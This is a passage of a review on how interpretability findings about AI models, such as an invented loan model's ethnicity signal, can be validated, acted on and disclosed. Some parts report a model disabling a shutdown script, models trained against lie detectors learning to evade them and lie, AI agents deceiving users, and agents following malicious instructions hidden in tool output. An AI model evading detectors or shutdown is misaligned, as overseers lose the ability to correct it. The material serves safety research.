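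The value of the test also differs between actors. Without it, the deployer does best to do nothing, since the 0.1% chance of a fault is below its threshold, and its expected loss is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 per model. With the test, the deployer reviews only flagged models. It then loses about 0.01 on needless reviews and 0.001 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.0025 on missed faults, or about 0.0125 in total. The test is therefore worth up to 0.0375 per model to the deployer, but nothing to a regulator whose only option is suspension, because neither result would change the regulator's decision.

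A regulator usually has options that do less harm if there is no fault. If demanding the developer's test records did 2 units of harm when there was no fault, and prevented the same loss of 50 units when there was one, the threshold would be 2/52, or 3.8%, and one flag would be enough to act.

The deployer's decision also depends on whether it includes the full harm to applicants in L, as it should. In the earlier example about choosing not to look, the bank expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm it caused. If it counted only a fifth of the loss here, L would be 10 and the threshold would rise to 1/11, or 9.1%. The bank would then ignore a flag that it should clearly act on given the full harm.

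### Repeating the test

If one flag is not enough, the regulator can ask for a second test. Suppose this test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. It would flag about 90 of the 95 faulty models that the first test flagged, but only about 10 of the 999 sound ones. The probability of a fault after two flags is 90.0%, just below the regulator's threshold. A third independent flag would raise it to 99.9%, which would justify suspension.

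This depends on the tests' errors being independent. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes the same pattern for a rare disease. A single positive result is negligible evidence, and repeating the test settles the matter only if each repetition errs independently, given whether the patient is ill. If the errors are correlated, a sound model wrongly flagged by the first test is likely to be wrongly flagged by the second too.

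*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out the standard correction, which adds a covariance term to the product of the two tests' probabilities. If f is the false-alarm rate and ρ is the correlation between the two tests among sound models, both tests flag a sound model with probability f² + ρf(1 − f). When f is 1%, the first term is only 0.0001, so even a small correlation makes the second term much larger. The table applies the same correlation to faulty models and again starts with 100,000 models.

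| Correlation between the tests | Faulty models flagged twice | Sound models flagged twice | Probability of a fault after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 20 | 82.0% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 109 | 45.4% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 504 | 15.5% |
| 1 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

A second test barely helps if its correlation with the first is 0.5, and it adds nothing if the correlation is 1, like rerunning the first test on the same data.

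The tutorial accepts tests as independent only if they rely on different biology, such as examining tissue by eye and looking for a pathogen's DNA. Two probes trained on the same labelled examples, at neighbouring layers of the same model, are much more like one test. In the loan case, a probe at another layer would probably pick up the same postcodes. Removing the signal and checking whether the recommendations change would be a better second test, as would analysing the bank's real decisions.

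The correlation between two tests' errors is hard to measure. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note the problem that arises when each study has evaluated only one of the tests. Such studies give each test's error rate but not how often both tests are wrong together. A regulator with two published probe results from different laboratories would have this problem, and should not multiply the error rates as if the tests were independent.

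### What a finding should state

The calculation shows that a decision-maker first needs to know the error rates at the threshold that will trigger action. Researchers usually report AUROC instead, which averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Gao tested monitors that read an AI agent's activations after it had received a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts.

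In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect false reports by AI agents. It had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when they set it to raise false alarms on 1% of honest turns. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. If the test in the invented example had caught 18.9% of faulty models instead of 95%, a model flagged once would have a 1.9% chance of being faulty, just below the threshold for even the deployer's cheap review.

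A deployer that stops the whole run at the first alarm also needs to know the false alarm rate per run. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If each turn carried an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest run of 16 turns would have about a 15% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

Researchers also need enough sound cases to support a claim of a low false-alarm rate. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives a minimum of 299 independent sound cases for claiming a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, researchers would have about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 299 tries. Finding that many cases is manageable for loan applications, but when the cases are whole models, as in the invented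 example, hardly anyone has 299 known to be sound, so a claimed false-alarm rate of 1% per model deserves suspicion.

The base rate, or how common the fault is, matters just as much. If one model in 100 were faulty, a single flag in the example would mean a 49.0% chance of a fault. If one in 10,000 were faulty, the chance would be only 0.9%, and the deployer should do nothing. Base rates for hidden faults are mostly guesses, and they vary between models. Zhang and colleagues put nine models under pressure to mislead users, and the rate of deceptive runs ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who can't estimate the base rate can still report the probability of a fault under several assumed rates.

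Whoever reports a finding should also state what kind of causal evidence supports it. In the loan case, a correlation would justify further tests, and an experiment showing that the signal affects recommendations would justify changing how the bank uses the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* adds a third level, which concerns what would have happened for one particular input if the activations had been different. Neither the correlation nor the experiment can establish this. A rejected applicant who wants compensation needs evidence at this level, because the claim depends on whether that person would otherwise have got the loan.

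The same paper includes a pilot survey of 185 claims from interpretability papers, in which 53.5% used language that could imply stronger causal evidence than the method provides. AI models classified the claims and agreed only moderately about the strength of the wording. The researchers warn against treating the figure as the share of findings that are wrong.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) found that none of ten prominent papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of those assumptions. Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. This information would help a developer more than another accuracy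 score, because it would show which follow-up experiment could overturn the finding.

A finding's scope is the model version, instructions, inputs and population behind it. Error rates can change when any of these changes. In Gao's tests, two monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. The loan researcher's finding applies to the published model, made-up applications and the researcher's own instructions. The bank has to give the finding less weight or repeat the test with its own model, applications and instructions.

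The last requirement is a list of alternatives with their rough costs, since C depends on the action. The researcher often can't supply this list, because only the bank knows what a week of manual screening would cost and only the developer knows what retraining would cost. A researcher who doesn't know who will use a finding can instead report how useful it is at many thresholds, using a method described by Hullman and colleagues. If one signal does better than another at every threshold, it is more useful whatever the costs.

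Each actor needs different parts of this evidence. A researcher deciding whether to write to the bank needs very little, since a letter takes little effort and the researcher can state any doubts in it. The bank mainly needs error rates and a base rate for its own applicants. A developer considering retraining needs causal evidence, because removing a signal the model doesn't use would cost money and change nothing. An auditor should ask for the raw counts and test cases in order to recalculate the error rates. A regulator that may suspend a model needs all of this, and also needs to know whether the separate tests could all have been wrong for the same reason.

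## Does locating a fault inside a model mean that it can be fixed?

People can have good evidence of a fault without knowing how to remove it. If further tests in the loan-screening case confirmed that the ethnicity signal affects the model's recommendations, steering against the signal or deleting it might still not fix the model. Such repairs often failed in experiments from 2025 and 2026, even when a probe detected the problem almost perfectly. Changing the training data or retraining the model has worked better, but usually only the developer can do it.

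### A test on medical messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability methods could correct models that overlook medical emergencies. The test used 400 short patient cases. A physician wrote 200, and the rest were anonymised messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 were harmless. Two models wrote advice on each case. A program counted a hazard as caught if the advice included a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

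Steerling-8B, which is designed to pass information through 33,732 labelled concepts, caught 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, caught 65, or 45%. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap and tried four ways to close it. The table gives the best result for each, along with a control that changed random concepts. The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote.

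| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts (control) | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard-related SAE features to the levels typical of caught hazards | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
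| Steering at layer 23 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did no better than random changes, and SAE steering changed nothing. The last two methods are nearly the same, since both add the average difference between the activations for caught and missed hazards. The better of them raised the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 of 144, but only at the highest strength tested. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five misses and caused five new ones, while a random direction corrected seven and caused seven.

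### How far the result can be trusted

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting Qwen's 45.1% from the probe's 98.2%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the probe's is an AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, while Qwen's is the share of hazards that its answers caught.

The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were misses, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%. The gap is therefore at least 44 points, close to the reported figure.

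A bigger problem is that the program used to score Qwen's answers did not detect advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version counted 105 hazards (73%) as caught by Qwen, which cuts the gap to as little as 17 points. About 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards were therefore not missed, and some of the 19 corrections may have been changes in wording rather than in medical advice.

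The probe's score is also hard to interpret because most hazards came from one source and most harmless cases from another. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages, so labelling every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have relied heavily on word choice. Differences between the two sources can't fully explain the score, since the probe must have classified at least 185 of the physician's 200 cases correctly. But only 12 of the real messages were hazards, and the probe could have missed all of them and still reached its published accuracy.

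The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

The steering result probably reflects a real effect, since a random direction at half the top strength did more harm than good. But the researchers derived the steering direction from the same hazards they tested it on, which makes the method look more effective than it is. The reported corrections also don't show whether steering made the model raise more false alarms on harmless messages.

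The study covers one task and two models that are small by current standards. It supports the conclusion that changing activations while a small model ran corrected a minority of its errors, which is narrower than the claim in the title.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Other researchers have found the same pattern in very different tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Google models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, depending on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. *AxBench* also measured how well most of the methods detected the concept in text.

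| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking for the concept in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
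| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected the concept better than most methods but was among the worst at steering the model. Choosing SAE features that detected the concept better made steering slightly worse. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the SAE result. They chose features with the help of labelled forum posts, tuned the steering strength for each one, and came close to LoRA's performance. Prompting still did better, though they note that developers train these models to follow instructions, which favours prompting. To fix a fault, it therefore makes sense to try rewriting the instructions before steering.

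The best detector of a concept can be a bad way to control it. Suppose activation A is the sum of a concept and some unrelated noise, while activation B contains only the same noise. The best detector is A − B, because the noise cancels out. But steering along A − B also pushes B down, when it should change only A, because B has nothing to do with the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best directions for detecting and steering concepts in three models. Under simple assumptions, the best direction for detection is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ describes how activations vary together within each group. They tested a range of directions between Σ⁻¹Δμ and Δμ, at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model,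 layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection was.

Choosing a better direction won't help if the model uses the same activations for something else, such as producing correct answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines medical exam questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe could recognise these failures to some extent, but 29 ways of steering, tested on 1,273 questions, brought no improvement. About 88% of the direction for this fault overlapped with the general difference between right and wrong answers, and deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

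The relevant information may also be spread too widely for one direction to capture. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering redirected an agent to the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Copying in all the activations for 12 pieces of text from another run redirected it in 20.8%. Steering can also make the fault worse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction in models' activations perfectly separated fake names from real ones, but steering along it made the models fabricate more.

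### Repairs through data and training

Findings have led to better repairs when researchers used them to decide what a model should learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examined Dolci, a public dataset of paired answers with one answer in each pair marked as better. Developers use such pairs to shape a model's behaviour. The researchers ran an SAE over both answers in each pair and looked for features that were more common in the preferred ones. These differences predicted quite accurately which features would become more common after training (R² = 0.9).

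One prediction was worrying because some of the pairs rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Models trained on the dataset did refuse fewer harmful requests than before. To repair this, Bhalla and colleagues changed the reward that guides training from r to r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a wanted feature instead. Across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the changed reward restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently and kept much of the general improvement from training.

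The method worked less well on four narrower faults, such as flattering users about their physics theories. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in invented web links was statistically significant. Bhalla and colleagues think the narrow faults overlap with broader behaviours, much the same problem Liu found with steering.

Removing bad training examples can also work. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that estimated how each demonstration affected the robot's performance and achieved the best results in its field with only 33% of the original data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a small language-model experiment in which a reviewer inspected the internal features that suspicious training pairs affected and removed the pairs that seemed to teach the wrong lesson. Of three fine-tuned models, only the one trained on the remaining pairs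 beat the original model on both tests of whether it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The full set had just 200 pairs, and a second reviewer agreed only moderately with the first.

Model editing comes closest to finding a fault and fixing it in place. Engineers change selected weights to correct a fact or behaviour without retraining the whole model. Orgad and colleagues count such repairs among the field's most actionable results, but add that they are not yet fully practical. Liu cites a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues that finding where a model stores a fact does not predict whether an edit will succeed, so even when an edit works, locating the fact is not the reason.

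*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims, using probes to compute the reward. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each one, and a second set of probes graded its response. Computing these rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a larger model check the claims with web searches.

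The retrained model made 58% fewer false claims, but only with the probes still running and the system choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. On its own, it made 10% fewer. The original model made roughly 31% fewer with the flagging probes attached and its corrections inserted as it wrote. In this experiment, monitoring the original model reduced false claims more than retraining it and switching off the monitor.

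### When the detector becomes the target

Training a model against a detector can improve its score either by removing the bad behaviour or by changing it so that the detector misses it. In the second case, the fault remains and the developer can no longer rely on the detector to find it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

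In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training a model with a lie detector that reads its activations makes it honest. They simulated human reviewers who prefer a convincing lie to an awkward truth. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, lying scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, so telling the truth scores higher once t exceeds one third. But this assumes that the model can't predict which lies will be caught. If it learns to tell only lies that the detector misses, it can score 2 points every time.

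When the model learned by trying out its own answers, some versions evaded the lie detector and lied in more than 85% of responses. Others became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because training kept them close to the original model. When the model learned from a fixed set of paired answers, which gave it less chance to discover evasions, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

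Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that training a model with a probe can preserve probes' ability to detect toxicity. They used paired answers to make a small model less toxic. When a probe chose the better answer in each pair, separate probes that played no part in the training had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.866 when an ordinary text classifier chose. A different method, which penalised toxic activations directly, made the probe less accurate, but training a new probe restored most of the accuracy.

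This is encouraging, but the experiment ran only once, and toxicity is an easy case because anyone can read the new model's answers, label the toxic ones and train another probe. Developers would most need a new probe when they are worried about hidden deception, but they may then have no reliable labels to train it on.

Prasad and colleagues instead had their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not mislead them by changing its own activations. It could still have learned wording that misled the probes, but they graded as well after training as before. The researchers warn that longer training might change this.

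Some people think developers should avoid the practice altogether. Wehner and Fritz cite the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls it "The Most Forbidden Technique". The best argument for avoiding it is that a working method of detecting faults is worth more than a modest improvement to the model, especially if nobody can tell when the method has stopped working. Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, replies that the technique could plausibly be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out. Nanda doesn't know whether using it on leading models would do more good than harm, and thinks it would be too cumbersome to adopt for those models soon.

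These positions are compatible if research continues on small models while developers keep some detectors out of training. A detector kept out of training can still fail, since a model that learns to evade one probe may evade similar ones. But it is a much better check on a repair than one used in training.

### What a finding can support first

If a detector works but the repair doesn't, the detector can still be used to refer cases to a person, as Basu and colleagues suggest for their own probe. On their 400 cases, it would have sent at least 129 of the 144 hazards to a nurse or doctor, along with at most 15 harmless cases. The best steering caught 80 hazards by the original way of counting. Before using the probe, a clinic would have to test it on far more real messages, because 12 real hazards are too few to rely on.

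Referral has limits too. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. Admissions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the models' answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors they repeated consistently. Liu's probe for deciding when a model should abstain had an AUROC of just 0.610 on new questions. A detector that weak would miss many errors and send people many correct answers to check.

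Still, a finding can justify a warning or a referral before it justifies a repair, because a repair requires a cause that someone can change without damaging the rest of the model. A referral requires only a signal that is right often enough and staff who can handle the cases it flags.

So the actor best placed to repair a fault may not be the one who should act first. In the loan case, the bank should take its own precautions as soon as the researcher warns it, while the developer investigates. If the bank waited for a repair, applicants would bear the risk for months, and the repair might never work. The developer should still try to repair the model, because other banks may be using it without precautions.

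Suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty on whatever the researcher's probe detects, then publishes the new version. If the probe now finds no ethnicity signal, the bank can't tell whether the model has stopped using ethnicity or represents it in a way the probe misses. The developer should therefore say which detectors it used in training, and the bank should check the new version with a different test, such as comparing recommendations for applications that differ only in postcode.

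## What should researchers do with a finding they cannot act on themselves?

In the loan-screening case, neither the bank nor the developer knows about the ethnicity signal. The university researcher could publish the result in a paper, but the bank's lending staff are unlikely to read interpretability papers. If they did read this one, they still might not know what to do.

### Why findings stall

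Publication incentives are part of the reason. Orgad and colleagues write that a conference may accept an interpretability paper just because its method is new, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no such agreed standard. The loan researcher could therefore publish a more accurate probe without finding out whether the signal affects lending. A colleague who spent the same months helping the bank test its system might have nothing to publish.

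Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. This figure may overstate the problem at the workshop, because one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted. The share across the field is probably higher, because these researchers had chosen a workshop about practical use.

Another obstacle is that many studies test only how a language model predicts a single next word, often using a small model and an artificial task. Their results may not carry over to, say, a bank's model that writes several paragraphs about an applicant before making a recommendation. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. Users would rather know whether a method works better than rewriting the model's instructions, and the steering methods compared in AxBench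 did not.

Using an interpretability method requires specialist software, a good grasp of how models work inside and, usually, access to the weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that people often justify interpretability by citing the dangers of the most powerful models, but many of those models are closed. An outside researcher therefore has to study an open model and hope that the result holds for a closed one.

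### Who used earlier findings

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measured how much other researchers had used this kind of work. It traced citations among 185,384 papers, starting from everything that two leading language-processing conferences published between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field in 2024. The results mostly predate the current work on SAEs, and they also cover studies of models' behaviour that didn't look inside a model.

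Interpretability research influenced other work more than its critics might have expected. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, and only nine respondents said the research didn't affect their own. Over a third of the 456 outside papers that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the subfield did not draw heavily on any interpretability research. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for the field's recent progress than outsiders did.

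Orgad and colleagues cite this study as evidence that interpretability's impact has been mainly conceptual. That fairly describes the citations, which were more often for background than for a method, but it leaves out the new methods. A bigger limitation is that the study measured researchers' influence on other researchers. Only one respondent had a non-research job in industry, so the survey can't show whether findings led companies to change their models.

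The survey also asked what was missing from interpretability research. A quarter of the answers mentioned a unified picture of how models work, and the next most common complaint was a lack of practical use. A tenth mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods to trust, which is probably the complaint a bank would share.

### Does research have to be useful?

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to plan for practical use from the start, and offer a checklist with six steps:

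1. Define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who could act on the results.
3. Say which decisions or changes the results make possible.
4. Where possible, carry out the proposed action and measure its effects.
5. Test on realistic data and large models.
6. Judge the work by practical measures, such as whether it beats prompting or fine-tuning, holds up across models, leaves other abilities intact and produces explanations that its audience can use.

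The loan researcher has identified a problem and an audience, and could propose that the bank withhold postcodes from the model. The fourth step is harder because only the bank can change how it screens real applicants. The checklist would improve what the researcher hands over, but it doesn't cover how to hand it over.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) ask for a bigger change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. They used to aim for near-complete explanations of neural networks, but were disappointed by their own and others' progress. They now choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a "proxy task", a measurable task that tracks progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore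 the model's internals.

The team's work on SAEs shows why they changed course. They spent much of 2024 on it and improved their scores on the standard measures, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds a model's activations from a given number of features. But they couldn't tell what a smaller error meant for anyone who wanted to use an SAE. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

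Another of their cases is a warning to anyone about to report something alarming. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. This looked like a model resisting human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

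Nanda and colleagues allow researchers to follow their curiosity for a fixed period. Researchers should then show that their insight helps with a proxy task. If it doesn't, they should extend the period only once. Nanda's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600, glassmakers on Murano made spectacles, a very practical invention. In 1609, Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass and built a telescope that could pick out ships fifty miles away, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to study what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even without a practical reason.

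A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he hoped to clarify the great scientific disputes of his day. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revision brings Bau closer to Nanda and colleagues, who also want curiosity to have some direction. The two sides still disagree about whether researchers can tell in advance which work will matter. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected research, but they reply that many researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. Neither side offers figures on how researchers divide their time, so it is hard to tell whether the next project should be a practical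 one.

The dispute about what to study hardly matters for the loan researcher, who already has a result that may affect people applying for loans now. The researcher has a duty to pass it on because they know about the risk, whatever their reason for doing the research.

### Checking one another's findings

A company that receives such a report has to decide whether to believe it, and peer review may not be enough. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network performed the same task. Someone who read only one of them would not have known about the contradiction. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

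Lan and colleagues propose a three-part system of continuous review to run alongside peer review. The first part is a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of a finding at any time. Much of this material is now scattered across social media, forums and private messages. The second is a set of guidelines that users would base on the checks that had proved most useful, and revise as methods changed. The third is software to record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the software would alert everyone following a claim that relied on it.

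Their worked example is an invented study of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study used activation patching to identify the parts of the model responsible for labelling a case "urgent". The auditors check the data, rerun part of the experiment and get similar results. But they notice that the study measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. They calculate the difference

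Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent),

where z is the score that the model gives each answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. Several parts that had looked important now have no effect, or the opposite effect.

For example, suppose the model initially gives "urgent" a probability of 20%, "non-urgent" 20% and all other words 60%. After patching, it gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The probabilities of "urgent" and "non-urgent" have both doubled, so the two are still equally likely and Δℓ is zero before and after patching. The loan researcher could make the same mistake by measuring the probability of "approve" without comparing it with that of "reject".

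Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. This is their answer to people who would object that the field is too young for standards, or that standards would discourage new ideas. They add that general techniques such as activation patching will probably last even if particular versions don't. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof.

Finding people to do the checking is harder, because, as Lan and colleagues admit, it takes time and brings little prestige. They suggest that researchers build a public record of their reviews and replications, much as programmers display their code, but the platform for this has no users yet. For now, the loan researcher can use Lan and colleagues' list of common errors and ask a colleague to try to reproduce the result.

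### How software researchers report flaws

People who find security holes in software have faced a similar problem for decades. They can't repair another company's program, and if they publish the hole immediately, criminals may use it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the compromise that emerged. The researcher reports the hole privately and keeps it from the public for a limited time, usually a few months, while the company repairs it, but can still tell others who are affected. A coordinator can help when several companies share the problem. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988, helped companies arrange repairs and published advisories afterwards.

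AI has no equivalent that works across companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

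The survey also suggests that interpretability findings fit badly into these systems. Building on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, the researchers define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw is an incident if it has already caused harm or broken a policy, and a hazard if it may lead to an incident. The loan researcher has at most found a hazard. Five of the 12 systems accept hazards, but none of the five belongs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Laws that require companies to report incidents may not cover such a finding either.

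FLARE-AI is the researchers' own attempt at a better way to report AI flaws. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw. A reporter answers six required questions, and up to about 30 in all, then chooses who should receive the report. It launched in July 2026 as a demonstration, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivers reports to only a few organisations so far. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

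Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearing house. It would grade each report against a public standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a date for publication. It would also publish statistics on how long each developer took to fix the problems reported to it. They are mainly concerned with jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and much of their evidence is personal experience. For example, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a serious failure of its model's safeguards and received only an automated reply. Researchers need a plan for when this happens, although one unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general.

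A clearing house would attract attackers if it kept reports of unrepaired flaws in one place. Partly for this reason, Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI not to keep the reports. That makes it safer, but someone else has to track whether a company has responded.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A software company can usually correct faulty code and send out an update, but a model's developer may have no reliable repair, as the experiments on steering and retraining showed. Google has argued against running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, partly because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. But blocking a prompt is easier than removing a model's association between postcodes and ethnicity. The deadline for interpretability findings should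 therefore apply to things a company can certainly do, such as answering the report, testing for the problem and warning users.

The fault may also be in many models. Developers train on similar text, so several models might link postcodes with ethnicity. A fault in one model can also affect many products. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* notes that dozens of products may use the same underlying technology. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With an open-weight model, the researcher may not know whom to tell, because there is no complete list of the companies that use it.

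Legal protection is weaker too. Testing a company's model for harmful outputs can break its terms of use, and existing promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but their programmes for the most dangerous material require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from revealing even resolved flaws without the company's consent. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks has no such agreement and lets researchers share their findings with other developers, which shows that more open programmes are possible.

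The loan researcher has less to fear because they ran a downloaded model on a university computer, not on the developer's service. The model's licence may still set conditions, and the bank could threaten legal action if the researcher accused it of discrimination. The researcher would be sensible to talk to the university's lawyers before writing to either company.

Publishing the finding that a model can infer ethnicity from postcodes also gives attackers much less to use than publishing a security hole would, and it lets other lenders know that they should check their own models. The main reasons to wait are that the finding may be wrong and that the companies may need time to prepare. These reasons justify a shorter delay than a dangerous security hole would.

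### Handing over the loan finding

The researcher should first try to disprove the result. Besides the usual check with random labels, the researcher can compare the probe with a simple table of the ethnic groups living in each postcode. If the table predicts ethnicity as well as the probe does, the probe may have shown only that the model read the postcode. The researcher should then change the postcode on otherwise identical applications and see whether the recommendations change. This test doesn't involve the model's internals, and the bank's own staff could repeat it. Finally, a colleague who had no part in the work should rerun the analysis from the saved files.

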